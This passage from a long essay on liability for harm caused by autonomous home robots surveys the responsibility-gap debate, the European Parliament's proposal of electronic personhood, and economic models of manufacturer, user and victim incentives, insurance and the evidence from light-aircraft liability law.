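Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, a 2020 paper by Tigard, opposes both those who would halt the technology because of a gap and those who hope to bridge it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI causes one, and *Responsibility gaps and technology* attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to any advanced machine. That diagnosis is plausible for Matthias's lift, because whether the company is responsible depends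 less on the lift's software than on whether knowing an error rate counts as knowledge.

### Someone to pay and someone to punish

Matthias usually treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher separates who should compensate a victim from who deserves punishment. A victim who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and harm from behaviour that a robot learned after it was sold may not have been foreseeable. Strict liability removes this requirement, and a public insurance fund could pay the victim without anyone winning a lawsuit. Danaher therefore considers gaps in compensation fairly easy to close.

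If he is right, Matthias's argument removes one ground for liability but leaves others. Matthias could object that it is also unjust to make people pay for what they could not control. Porter cites an answer from the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who justified such liability by the principle that a person who seeks gain must accept the cost of the associated risks. This principle fits a robot manufacturer well, but it is less suited to a frail person who needs a lifting robot to stand up.

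Danaher is more concerned about punishment. People who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves to suffer in return, and robots will cause more harm as they take over more tasks. A robot lacks the moral capacities needed to deserve punishment. Its makers usually won't deserve it either, because retributive blame requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. People will therefore want to punish someone and find no one who deserves it, which he calls the retribution gap.

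He supports the first premise with experiments in which people punished rule-breakers even when doing so left them worse off, and with work by the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people match punishments to how blameworthy the offender is. He also mentions that a robot killed a worker at a German car plant in 2015, which some people called the first robot homicide. The 2020 study of people's urge to punish machines fits his prediction. These findings describe a desire to punish and can't show that anybody ought to satisfy it.

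A believer in retribution could reply that no gap exists, because if nobody deserves punishment, then nobody is escaping punishment they deserve. Danaher accepts this reply on its own terms. But he worries that people who still want to punish someone may make a scapegoat of an engineer, or lose trust in courts that refuse to convict anyone. He also sees an opportunity, since when there is no culprit, people might be more willing to listen to those who would rather reduce harm than punish.

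Danaher describes experiments by Hinds and colleagues that suggest people might vent their anger on the robot. Participants held robots more responsible when the robots were more autonomous or more humanlike, and less responsible when the robots explained what they were doing. Of these features, only autonomy has an obvious bearing on who was at fault. A company could use these results to deflect blame by selling a humanlike robot that never explains its actions, and Danaher warns that this would be most troubling where the company did deserve blame.

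Another proposal is to punish senior managers for their robots' misdeeds, as military law holds commanders responsible for their troops. Managers who knew the rule beforehand would have a strong reason to be careful. But Danaher cites General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed for crimes by Japanese troops in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of what they did. Imprisoning a manager for a learning error she could not have detected would repeat the injustice that Matthias wanted to avoid, but ordering her company to pay would not.

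In a later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that such gaps are sometimes welcome. This is easier to accept for blame than for compensation. A family whose child is hurt may be better off without a search for an engineer to blame, but they still have to pay for treatment.

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, argues that people could hold artificial systems responsible in some ways, including through sanctions that change how they behave. He grants that this falls short of the full responsibility people ascribe to one another. Porter thinks that no current system is a moral agent, but that a future one might bear a small share of responsibility if it learned to act with genuine regard for others. Correcting a robot may well prevent another accident, but it doesn't compensate the person already hurt, and the robot would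 need money to do that.

### Electronic persons

A legal person is anything that can own property, owe debts and appear in court in its own name. Companies are legal persons, although they have no body or feelings. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, presented a draft report to the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee that proposed extending the idea to robots. At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could have the status of "electronic persons", with specific rights and obligations, including one to make good any damage they caused.

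The Parliament adopted a milder version on 16 February 2017. The resolution placed the new status "in the long run", dropped the reference to specific rights, and asked the European Commission to consider it as one option among several. The others included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and a register linking each robot to its fund by an individual number. Another would have limited the liability of manufacturers, owners and users who contributed to a fund or jointly took out insurance. The resolution was not a law, and it stated that responsibility must, at least for the present, lie with a human and not a robot.

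In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected to the proposal in an open letter to the Commission. They disputed the claim that victims would be unable to prove who was liable, and thought the proposal overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do. They also argued that no existing form of personhood would fit robots. A status modelled on human beings would give robots human rights, and the company model assumes there are people who represent and direct the company.

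The Commission did not take up the idea. An expert group it had appointed concluded in 2019 that liability did not require giving autonomous systems legal personality. In October 2020 the Parliament itself took the same position in a new resolution.

### What a robot's personhood could achieve

The idea could still have merit even though one proposal failed. Its most practical advantage would be speed. If a remote employee, a shared model and an owner's instructions all contributed to an accident, the victim could claim from the robot's fund at once, while the people and companies involved argued over their shares of the liability. For someone facing medical bills, that might be worth more than a larger award after years in court.

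But this benefit comes from the fund, not from personhood. A legislature could require insurance for every robot and let victims claim directly from the insurer, while the robot remained property. The 2017 resolution listed insurance and funds as options separate from personhood, so even the Parliament did not treat personhood as necessary for them.

The case for holding a robot responsible is stronger when it has no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a hypothetical AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harms somebody, the victim has no one to sue. The paper cites maritime law as a precedent. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so claimants can sue the ship itself. A court can arrest the ship and, if nobody comes forward to defend it and pay, sell the ship or its cargo. A court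 might likewise seize an AI system's money or stop its software.

The proposal doesn't depend on the machine being conscious. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an AI system could be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote. It would also need what the paper calls an address, a stable identity through which people can find it and enforce its duties. The address might be an entry in a register or a cryptographic identifier.

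This is an attractive way to deal with software that has outlived everyone connected with it. It helps less with physical robots, which usually stand in somebody's home or warehouse and use that person's electricity. A robot could still be ownerless if, for example, it kept making deliveries for fees and paying for its charging after its company had dissolved. Ships are worth a great deal, but a second-hand delivery robot would not sell for enough to cover a serious injury. The robot would need insurance or a reserve that someone had paid for while it still had an owner. A general fund for victims of unidentified or ownerless robots could also pay, without treating the robot as a person.

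### The liability shield

The best-known reply to robot personhood comes from Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They argue that giving a robot legal personality would be a mistake, though they accept that a legislature could do it, since the law has given legal personality to other things that are not human. Manufacturers and owners could use the robot to avoid liability while they kept the profits. A robot that violated someone's rights could not really be held accountable, because it might have no assets and would not experience punishment as a penalty.

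The New York case *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) shows how such a shield works with companies. In 1962 a taxi hit and severely injured John Walkovszky. The taxi belonged to a company with only two cabs and the legal minimum of insurance, $10,000 per cab. William Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies, which Walkovszky said were really one business. The state's highest court refused to make Carlton pay personally on the claim as it stood. The majority thought the legislature should raise the required insurance if it was too low. Judge Keating, dissenting, thought the owners had deliberately left their companies with too little money to meet claims.

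The same problem would arise if each of those companies were replaced by a driverless taxi that is a legal person. The operator of a thousand such taxis could collect the fares each evening and leave each car with only its compulsory insurance. Courts can sometimes hold people liable for abusing a company, and they later allowed Walkovszky to proceed with an amended claim. They could presumably do the same when people abuse a robot's legal personhood. But the victim would have to litigate that question before receiving anything beyond the insurance, and quick compensation was supposed to be the main advantage of making the robot a person.

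Making the robot liable in place of its manufacturer and owner would protect them at the victim's expense. Supporters could avoid this objection by keeping manufacturers and owners liable alongside the robot, but that would remove most of the reason for the new status, since compulsory insurance would do almost the same job. The dilemma does not arise for an ownerless robot, because there is nobody behind it to protect.

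Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also have a strong case about punishment, at least for present robots. A fine on a company takes money from its shareholders, who can replace its managers, whereas an electronic person need not have shareholders. Seizing a dangerous robot or stopping its software could still protect the public, but this doesn't require making the robot a legal person, since regulators can already order recalls of dangerous products.

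### Would a funded robot leave people a reason to prevent errors?

That depends on who pays into the fund and on whether safer robots cost them less. Take an invented robot that has a 2 in 1,000 chance, over its working life, of causing an injury that costs €50,000. A better sensor would halve the chance and add €40 to the cost of each robot. The expected harm falls from €100 to €50, so the sensor is worth fitting. Whether the manufacturer would gain by fitting it depends on the rule:

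| Who pays for the injury | What the sensor saves the manufacturer per robot | Does a €40 sensor pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer, in full | €50 | Yes |
| The robot's fund, from a fixed fee paid at sale | €0 | No |
| The robot's fund, up to €20,000, which the manufacturer must refill | €20 | No |
| The robot's fund, in full, from fees that match each model's risk | €50 | Yes |

A robot that pays damages from a fund can leave its manufacturer with as good an incentive to prevent harm as direct liability would, but only if the fund covers the whole loss and its fees rise with the risk. The 2017 resolution raised the choice between one fee at sale and regular payments, and between a single fund for all robots and one for each category. Regular payments let the fund charge more after accidents. A single fund with equal fees would make careful manufacturers subsidise careless ones.

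If the manufacturer pays every fee, the fund gives an owner no financial reason to keep the robot away from the stairs. And because a learning robot's behaviour changes, a fee based on last year's accidents may be wrong after this year's update. Insurers face the same problem when they cover a manufacturer, so it is not an objection to personhood in particular, but personhood does not help to solve it either. The incentive to take care comes from charging people according to the risk they create, and they may be too poor to pay for all the harm they cause whether or not the robot is a person.

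### Where the three views part

Some people hold that humans are responsible for a robot's planning and learning errors, others that nobody is, and others that the robot should be. These views disagree on several points, and evidence could settle only some of them.

1. **Must a person foresee the particular accident, or only its kind?** Matthias sets the higher standard. Which standard is fair is a moral question, but records of accidents could show how much depends on it. If most learning errors turned out to be of kinds that engineers already knew about, few cases would fall into the gap.

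2. **Can the decision to sell or use a robot take the place of control at the moment of harm?** Porter says that it can. No observation of robots would refute her or Matthias, since they could agree on every fact about Tom's injury and still disagree about this.

3. **Is it fair to make a blameless party pay?** Facts about who profits from the robot and who can best spread the cost are relevant. People who agree on those facts may still differ over whether profit is a good enough reason.

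4. **Does liability make manufacturers, owners and users more careful?** Bryson's argument from incentives needs a positive answer, and Matthias's argument does not need any answer. Evidence could settle this one, by comparing accidents and spending on safety under different rules.

5. **How often would victims find nobody who can pay?** This is a matter of counting failed claims and finding out why they failed. Ownerless robots would have to be fairly common, and other funds inadequate, before the benefits of a new legal status could outweigh the risk of abuse.

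6. **Do victims need a culprit as well as compensation?** Researchers could test Danaher's prediction by asking people who have received full compensation whether they still want someone punished, and whether they trust the courts less if nobody is. A strong demand for punishment would still not show that anyone deserved it.

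## How liability rules change what each party does

Bryson's argument from incentives relies on people taking more precautions when they expect to pay for harm. The precautions they take depend on the conditions under which the law makes them pay. Economists developed much of this theory long before home robots were sold, and models of robot accidents still build on Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

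Shavell considers a driver who might hit a pedestrian. Under negligence, she avoids liability by driving carefully, and a court can check whether she was speeding. But the court does not ask whether her trip was worth making, so she may drive on a whim even though every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability, she pays whenever she hits someone, so she has a reason to drive carefully and also to stay home when the trip is worth less to her than the harm she can expect it to cause.

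Pedestrians, too, choose both how much to walk and how carefully. If they bear the loss when a careful driver hits them, they have a reason to consider both, but if drivers compensate every careful pedestrian they hit, pedestrians have no reason to walk less. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can get both parties to behave ideally, because they cannot both bear the whole loss. He describes choosing a rule as choosing the less bad option.

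The same reasoning applies to any precaution that a court cannot check. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) count research into safer machines among these precautions in *Liability for robots II*. A judge can find out whether an owner ignored a warning light, but would struggle to say whether a manufacturer should have spent another year teaching its robot to recognise vases. Negligence rules induce only the care that a court can verify. Only the party with residual liability, which pays for accidents that happen when everyone was careful, also has a reason to consider how much to use the machine or spend on research.

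Buyers can sometimes make sellers careful without liability. In Shavell's example, diners who know the risk of food poisoning at each restaurant avoid the dangerous ones. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen cannot charge more, and standards stay low. People who buy home robots are more like the diners who know only the average risk, because they cannot inspect a robot's planner in the shop. They also have less reason to pay extra to protect a neighbour's child than to protect their own.

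### A model with three parties

Guerra and colleagues build a model with a manufacturer, a user and a third-party victim. The user's control ranges from overriding the robot's decisions to only maintaining it and heeding its warnings. The model covers only harm that results from a robot's decision, such as when a robot surgeon mistakes healthy tissue for a tumour and cuts it out. It excludes cases such as a car hitting a pedestrian after its brakes fail, because that would have happened whoever was driving.

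They divide such accidents into two kinds. In a malfunction, the robot fails to carry out its algorithm's decision, or a bug makes it behave in a way nobody intended. In a design limitation, the robot behaves badly in a situation its designers did not foresee. *Liability for Robots* (2021), an earlier draft of the analysis, gives the example of a driverless car that cannot tell that a stretch of road is unusually slippery. The draft argues that product liability can deal with malfunctions, but that a court could not call this missing information a defect.

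Most of the errors that concern a home robot's owner are design limitations. The robot that broke the vase correctly carried out the plan its formula scored highest, in a room its designers had not allowed for. The robot that passed too close to the child had updated itself as programmed. A victim who could claim only for malfunctions would probably get nothing in either case.

The model adds up everything that accidents and their prevention cost society:

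social cost = (wz/r) · p(x, y) · L + wx + zy + r

- w is how much the user runs the robot, and x is the care she takes each time.
- z is how much the victim does whatever exposes him to the robot, and y is the care he takes each time.
- p(x, y) is the probability of an accident, which falls as either of them takes more care, though by less and less.
- L is the loss if an accident happens.
- r is what the manufacturer spends on developing the robot and improving it, including updates after sale.

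The first term is the expected harm, which grows with use and exposure and halves if the manufacturer doubles its research. The terms wx and zy are the costs of care, which recur each time. The manufacturer spends r only once, because an algorithm does not become less safe when people use it more. Economists call this kind of research a durable precaution. The formula also implies that research replaces human care, since an extra check by the user prevents less harm when the robot is already safe. A court that followed the model would expect less care from the owner of a safer robot.

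Guerra and colleagues propose a rule called manufacturer residual liability. If only the user was careless, the user pays for the accident, and if only the victim was careless, the victim bears the loss. If both were careless, the law can put the loss on the user, leave it with the victim or divide it between them. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot had a defect.

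Suppose an owner expects visitors to behave sensibly around her robot. She pays only for maintenance if she keeps it up, but she pays for the whole injury if she skips it and the robot hurts someone. She will therefore maintain the robot, provided that the court demands only care that is worth its cost. A visitor who expects the owner to be careful reasons the same way. In the model, both take due care, and the manufacturer pays for the accidents that still happen.

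### How much the manufacturer spends on research

The manufacturer wants to minimise the sum of its research spending, r, and the damages it expects to pay, wzpL/r. One more unit of research reduces those damages by wzpL/r². Spending more is worthwhile until this saving falls to 1, which happens when r is the square root of wzpL. This is also the best level of research for society, because the manufacturer pays for all the remaining harm.

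Let wzpL be 1,000,000, in any unit of money. If the manufacturer bears only a share of the loss, it minimises its spending, r, plus that share of the expected harm, so it spends less. The table leaves out the costs of care and drops fractions.

| Share of the loss the manufacturer bears | Research | Expected harm | Total cost | Harm that others bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
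| Half | 707 | 1,414 | 2,121 | 707 |
| A tenth | 316 | 3,162 | 3,478 | 2,846 |

If the manufacturer pays for only half the loss, the total cost rises by only 6%, because lower research spending offsets much of the cost of the extra accidents. But the expected harm rises by 41%, and other people now bear half of it. A liability system that lets manufacturers escape a fair amount of the loss could therefore be tolerable to someone who cares only about the total cost, but not to someone who cares about victims. If the manufacturer pays for only a tenth of the loss, the total cost is 74% higher than under full liability, and it hardly matters which of the two one cares about.

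These percentages depend on Guerra and colleagues' assumption that doubling research halves the harm, which they made partly to keep the mathematics manageable. They say their qualitative results also hold for more general formulas. If research did less to prevent accidents, a small share would raise the total by less.

### What shrinks the manufacturer's share

Even if a rule makes the manufacturer liable for all harm, the manufacturer may end up paying for only part of it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives two reasons why liability can fail to control risk: the party that caused the harm may be unable to pay for all of it, and it may never be sued.

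Suppose a start-up has assets of 200,000 and its robot causes an injury that costs 400,000. The start-up can lose only half of that amount, so it has only half as much financial reason to prevent the injury as it would if it had to pay in full. If only one victim in five can prove that the robot was the cause, the start-up's expected share falls to a tenth, as in the last row of the table. Courts could award five times the damages to make up for the four claims that fail, but this would not give the start-up more reason to prevent injuries, because it still could not lose more than 200,000.

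If a statute or an enforceable disclaimer blocks a class of claims, the manufacturer pays nothing for that harm, however rich it is and however strong the evidence. In the United States, airlines rather than autopilot makers have generally paid for accidents caused by autopilots, partly because the makers wrote careful disclaimers. A family with one robot cannot bargain with its supplier over safety as an airline can.

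A manufacturer that has closed down pays nothing for accidents, and its robots may stay in use for years. Guerra and colleagues suggest that courts could treat using an obsolete robot as negligent in itself, or that inspectors could withdraw approval for it. Manufacturers still in business have a reason to replace old robots because they pay for the accidents. They might offer free upgrades, set expiry dates or lease robots instead of selling them.

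If a careless user has no money or insurance, manufacturer residual liability leaves the victim with nothing, even if the manufacturer could easily pay. Guerra and colleagues contrast their rule with an earlier proposal by Hay and Spier, under which the manufacturer pays whatever an insolvent user cannot. A legislature could combine the two. Victims would be more likely to be compensated, but the manufacturer would then pay for some carelessness it could not prevent.

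### Overuse and the price of a robot

The rule gives users no reason to run the robot less, because a careful owner pays nothing when it hurts someone. She may send it on trivial errands. In the example, the manufacturer expects to pay 1,000 in damages. If that covers 100 hours of use, each hour carries an expected harm of 10. An owner who gains only 3 from an extra hour will still run the robot, at a net loss to society of 7.

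To fix this, Guerra and colleagues propose that the manufacturer charge for use. The right fee per unit of use is (z/r)pL, which is 10 an hour here. The owner then gives up the hour that was worth 3 to her. Robots can already record how far they have driven or how many operations they have performed, so a manufacturer could collect such a fee. The manufacturer does no less research when owners end up paying, because a safer robot has a lower fee and is easier to sell.

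However, a flat hourly fee would be too crude for a home robot, because carrying hot drinks among toddlers is much more dangerous than vacuuming an empty flat. To charge correctly for both, the manufacturer would have to know what the robot was doing and who was in the room, and many families would object to that. Victims also have no reason to reduce their exposure unless they pay for the robot's services, as a taxi passenger does. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge this and call their rule second-best.

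They also claim that in a competitive market the cheapest robots will be optimally safe. Their formal argument sets the price equal to the manufacturer's marginal cost, which they give as wzpL/r², so the price falls as research rises. This step does not work as written, because the expression is the harm that the last unit of research prevents, not the cost of making another robot. It also equals 1 at the best level of research, so every optimally safe robot would cost 1, however dangerous its job.

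Total cost, which Guerra and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, can still support the conclusion. A manufacturer that spends 1,000 on research and expects damages of 1,000 has to recover 2,000 from its customers. A rival that spends 500 and expects damages of 2,000 has to recover 2,500, as does one that spends 2,000 and expects damages of 500. The first manufacturer's robot is optimally safe and also the cheapest, so buyers can choose it by comparing prices without knowing anything about safety. "Safer means cheaper" holds only up to a point, however, because the robot with 2,000 of research is safer still but costs more.

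Research creates a further difficulty, because a firm pays for it once however many robots it sells. If the 1,000,000 refers to a firm with 1,000 robots, research and damages come to 2 per robot. For a newcomer with 250 similar robots, the 1,000,000 becomes 250,000. The newcomer's best choice is to spend 500 on research, which leaves its robots twice as dangerous as the large firm's, and it still has to recover 4 per robot. The large firm can undercut it and, once rivals have gone, charge more than its costs. The model's assumption of perfect competition would be hard to sustain in such an industry.

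### Why manufacturers gain from keeping logs

Under an ordinary negligence rule, the victim has to prove that the user was careless. That would be hard with a robot, since the victim rarely knows what the robot sensed or what warnings it gave. Under manufacturer residual liability, a careful victim is compensated whether or not the user was careless, and so has little reason to investigate.

A manufacturer escapes liability if it can prove that the user was careless, so it has a strong reason to collect evidence. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to fit robots with black boxes, cameras and decision logs. Users who know that the robot records when they ignore warnings will be more careful.

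But the manufacturer that designs the log also benefits from what it contains. It might record every warning the user dismissed but not how often the warnings were false. It could also write instructions that hardly anyone can follow, such as keeping children away from the robot at all times, and then treat every breach as negligence. Where the law reduces payments to careless victims, the manufacturer also gains from recording visitors. The incentive to keep evidence is therefore useful only if victims can obtain the full record and courts ask whether the instructions were reasonable.

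### Where the model fits home robots badly

The model applies only when a human has some control over the robot. Otherwise, the rule becomes strict liability for the manufacturer, with a defence if the victim was careless. That rule is still workable, but there is no user whose care the law can influence. The person who asked for the cup is close to this case, because he did not know which route the robot would take.

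Guerra and colleagues' model doesn't cover the broken vase, because in the home the owner is often also the victim. They leave such cases to product liability. In Shavell's 1980 example of a power lawnmower, a man who bears the cost of his own accidents has a reason to mow less often, which he loses if the manufacturer compensates him. Similarly, if the manufacturer paid for every vase, careful owners would have less reason to limit the robot's errands, but if owners paid, the manufacturer would have less reason to teach its robots about vases. The manufacturer can fix the fault in every home at once, so it seems the better party to pay, perhaps after the owner has paid a small fixed amount.

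A robot may be the work of several firms, with one training the base model and others building the arm or adapting the software for homes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) informally applies the economics of accidents to similar chains of firms behind AI agents. It warns that a party not exposed to liability will invest too little in preventing harm. It argues that the human supervisor who approves the last step is currently exposed, while the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not. Firms can divide liability by contract, but a small robot maker may not have the bargaining power to make a large model supplier accept its share.

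Learning undermines the assumption that research is a durable precaution. Guerra and colleagues write that there is no meaningful risk that anyone will "forget" a safer technology once it exists, but a robot that learns from its household can do something much like forgetting. The robot in the hall may have left the factory with safe habits and lost them over weeks of praise for speed. Spending 1,000 no longer buys lasting safety for such a robot, so part of r has to work like maintenance, with new spending on tests every time the robot's behaviour changes. Residual liability still gives the manufacturer a reason to pay for those tests.

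Guerra and colleagues say they offer only "theoretical conjectures", because no country had adopted their rule and so no one could observe its effects. Field studies would have to test whether manufacturers respond to liability as the model predicts.

### Damages paid to the state

Shavell (2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that even strict liability for manufacturers would leave the risk of collisions between driverless cars much as it would be without any liability. This is because the car owners who ultimately pay for the liability also receive the compensation. In his example, two cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the accident costs society $50,000. Each manufacturer pays for the harm to the other car and passes the cost to its own customer through a mileage fee. Each owner therefore pays $25,000 in fees and receives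 $25,000 in compensation, which leaves a net loss of $25,000, the same as without any liability.

Neither owner faces the full $50,000 loss from an accident. In Shavell's example, a safety feature that costs $1,000 prevents 0.025 accidents on average. It saves society $1,250 but saves the buyer only $625, which is less than its price, so the buyer does not want it. This resembles the row of the table in which the manufacturer bears half the loss. Shavell proposes that manufacturers or owners pay damages to the state and that victims bear their own losses. Each owner would then face the whole $50,000, and would choose the feature and travel a sensible number of miles.

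Guerra and colleagues object that the proposal would leave victims uncompensated and with no reason to sue. In the 2021 conference abstract *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Wagner calls the proposal so outlandish that lawmakers are highly unlikely to adopt it. He adds that if it were sound, legal systems would have developed in the wrong direction for more than two thousand years. This shows how radical the idea is, but not that its economics is wrong, a question Wagner leaves open.

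Shavell's argument for paying damages to the state matters less for home robots. It relies on two machines harming each other and both owners receiving compensation. When a robot hits a child, only the child is harmed, and a manufacturer that pays the child's family faces the whole cost. Paying the state instead might improve the child's incentives, but nobody else's. The proposal fits better in a shared warehouse where two companies' robots collide.

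### Can a court judge the design instead?

Negligence could do more if courts applied it to the manufacturer's design choices, since asking whether an algorithm was careful at the moment of the accident makes little sense. Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, extends the standard model to roads that humans and driverless cars share. He finds that several familiar negligence rules can produce efficient behaviour if the law rethinks its standards of fault for both humans and machines. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes one such standard, the "reasonable AI developer". A court would look at how robust the safeguards were, how humans could oversee the system and what constraints the developer chose for its training.

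This would work well for obvious omissions. A court could easily find that a company should have set a minimum distance from people that praise could not reduce. But Shavell doubts that courts could say whether a car's sensors should detect black ice, or how long a company should test a modified material. Courts would demand too much in some cases and too little in others, and they would miss some precautions. Strict liability avoids the problem because the manufacturer weighs every precaution it knows about, including those a court would miss.

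Existing product liability is less strict than its reputation suggests. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), American law has drifted towards negligence for design defects, so the victim has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The owner of the vase might do this by pointing to a robot that slows down near objects it can't identify. If a robot picked up a habit over weeks in one household, an expert might need the training record even to identify an alternative.

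Supporters of fault-based liability concede the most to strict liability when evidence is lacking. *Acting with AI* (2026) would assign liability by reconstructing how a person and an AI system divided the planning, but it accepts that strict liability serves victims better when no record of their interaction exists. Good logs therefore make negligence rules easier to apply, but manufacturers have more reason to keep logs under strict liability.

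Writers disagree about how much of the law needs to change. Epstein (2019) argues in *Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* that traffic rules should adapt to new technology but liability rules should not. Logue's 2019 proposal, published by the Cato Institute, would make carmakers liable for all car crashes on public roads, including those of cars with human drivers. This would give them a reason to prevent drivers' mistakes as well as their own. A similar rule for home robots would need some other way to penalize a user who sends the robot down wet stairs.

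Stricter liability can also keep useful robots off the market. Suppose a careful human driver causes an expected harm of 100 a year, which victims bear, while a robot that would replace her causes 60, which its manufacturer has to pay. The robot is safer, but its price includes 60 for accidents and hers includes nothing, so some buyers will keep the human driver. A manufacturer that cannot charge for all the benefits of its robot may give up even sooner. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes a related risk, that large developers may avoid building specialised AI agents if the law holds such agents to a higher standard of care. The best correction would be to make human drivers pay for their accidents on the same terms, but that would require reforming a much larger body of law.

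Lemley and Casey's *Remedies for Robots* (2019) examines what courts should order after finding someone liable, and argues that robots will require courts to rethink many current doctrines. The choice of remedy matters because damages influence a company only by costing it money. After the accident in the hall, a company might find it cheaper to pay the family than to retrain the robot. A court order to change the software would protect every household with the same model, but the judge would have to specify a safe distance, and too large a distance could leave the robot unable to get through the door.

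### Insurance

Shavell's 1980 analysis assumes that everyone is indifferent to risk, so a certain loss of 1,000 is as bad as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million. For a small robot maker, the chance of losing a million is worse, because that loss would ruin it. Insurance lets the maker pay a regular premium instead of bearing that risk. It also compensates victims when the maker could not have paid them itself.

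Like fees for a robot's fund, insurance premiums must vary with the risk to encourage safety. In the model, a fixed premium for full cover gives the manufacturer no reason to spend on research. If the manufacturer has to pay a tenth of each claim, its research spending rises to 316. If the insurer can observe the research and sets the premium equal to the expected harm, the manufacturer spends the full 1,000 again, even though the insurer pays every claim.

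Insurance can restore the incentive to prevent harm that insolvency weakens. A start-up with assets of 200,000 has little reason to worry about the second half of a 400,000 injury, because it could not pay for it. If the law requires the start-up to insure for the full amount, and the premium depends on the risk, its costs reflect the whole injury from the day it sells its first robot.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that moral hazard is typically greater when a policy covers harm to others than when it covers the policyholder's own losses. People insured against their own losses still want to avoid pain and injury, which money cannot fully compensate for. A fully insured owner will still keep the robot away from her own children, but she has less reason to protect a courier at the door. A distant manufacturer has even less reason, so insurers need to check manufacturers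 most closely.

Insurers can act before anyone is hurt, which gives them tools that courts lack. An insurer could charge less for a robot that slows down near unfamiliar objects, or refuse to cover an update until the manufacturer has tested it. Insurers need data to set these terms, however, and a new kind of robot has no record of claims. They also have no reason to reward a manufacturer for preventing harm when the law leaves victims to bear the losses, so a statute that grants manufacturers immunity removes the insurer's incentive to prevent those accidents.

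## Whether liability has made products safer in practice

Home robots are too new for anyone to compare their accidents under different liability rules. Economists have made such comparisons for light aircraft, medical implants and cars, using cases in which a new law or a wave of lawsuits suddenly changed who had to pay. Official investigations and court cases also show what individual companies did after their driverless or partly automated cars hurt someone.

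### Old aircraft and the people who fly them

In 1994 the United States Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which stopped people from suing the manufacturer of a small aircraft over an accident once the aircraft was more than 18 years old. Light aircraft last a long time, so manufacturers could previously face claims over planes they had built decades earlier. A typical manufacturer had up to 900 lawsuits a year in the early 1980s and 80 in 2001.

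*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) uses the law to test whether owners and pilots take more care when they can no longer claim compensation from the manufacturer. This is usually hard to measure because shifting losses from manufacturers to owners makes owners more careful but manufacturers less careful, so accidents could rise or fall.

The 1994 law largely avoided this problem. The manufacturers had designed and built the affected planes at least 18 years earlier, so only the owners and pilots could still do much to affect their safety. Helland and Tabarrok matched a sample of 20,000 aircraft from the federal register with accident records for 1982 to 2003. They compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones before and after the law, allowing for the model, the year of construction and the gradual effects of age.

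In their preferred estimate, losing the right to sue reduced a plane's annual chance of an accident by 11%, from about 7.4 to 6.6 in 1,000. The fall was almost the same among only the planes that turned 18 in successive years after 1994. When they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared, as it should if the real law was the cause. A stricter comparison of 17-year-old planes with 19-year-old ones suggested a fall of 15%, but that estimate was not statistically significant. The final paper appeared in 2012, and Tabarrok gives its estimate as 13.6% in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

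Owners seem to have achieved this partly by flying less. The proportion of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by 67%. The night-flying figure is less reliable than the main result because it comes from a survey of whole models, with only two years of data after the law. Pilots also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. Because careful pilots crash less, comparing these habits across all crashed planes could have been misleading, so Helland and Tabarrok also looked separately at crashes that investigators had blamed on weather alone.

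Tabarrok concludes that owners and pilots could avoid accidents more cheaply than manufacturers. That is plausible for a 30-year-old plane, whose pilot decides when, where and in what weather to fly. A home robot's owner makes some similar choices, such as whether to service the robot or let it work near the stairs, and the study supports making owners bear part of the loss when they choose badly. It gives little support for making them pay when the loss results from a route the robot chose without showing it to them.

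Robots differ from planes in two other ways that matter here. Losing the right to compensation gives a pilot a reason to take more care, because he protects himself by doing so, but it gives a robot's owner no new reason to protect a visitor, who may be the one at risk. And a manufacturer can do little to an old plane, but it can send an old robot new software overnight. A law that ended liability for robots after a fixed number of years would also remove a reason to keep sending those updates.

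Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by keeping old planes in use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which they say cut sales of new light aircraft by 90%. They estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% in 1981–2000. Higher prices also led some buyers to home-built planes, which have more accidents. The estimate depends on liability having caused the fall in sales, which could well have had several causes. But ageing is a real risk for robots too, because a family that can't afford a new model may keep an old one with worse sensors.

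Neither study measured whether the threat of lawsuits had made the planes' designs safer. Helland and Tabarrok deliberately held design constant, so their finding that manufacturers' liability made owners less careful doesn't show that liability is useless.

### Suppliers who stopped selling

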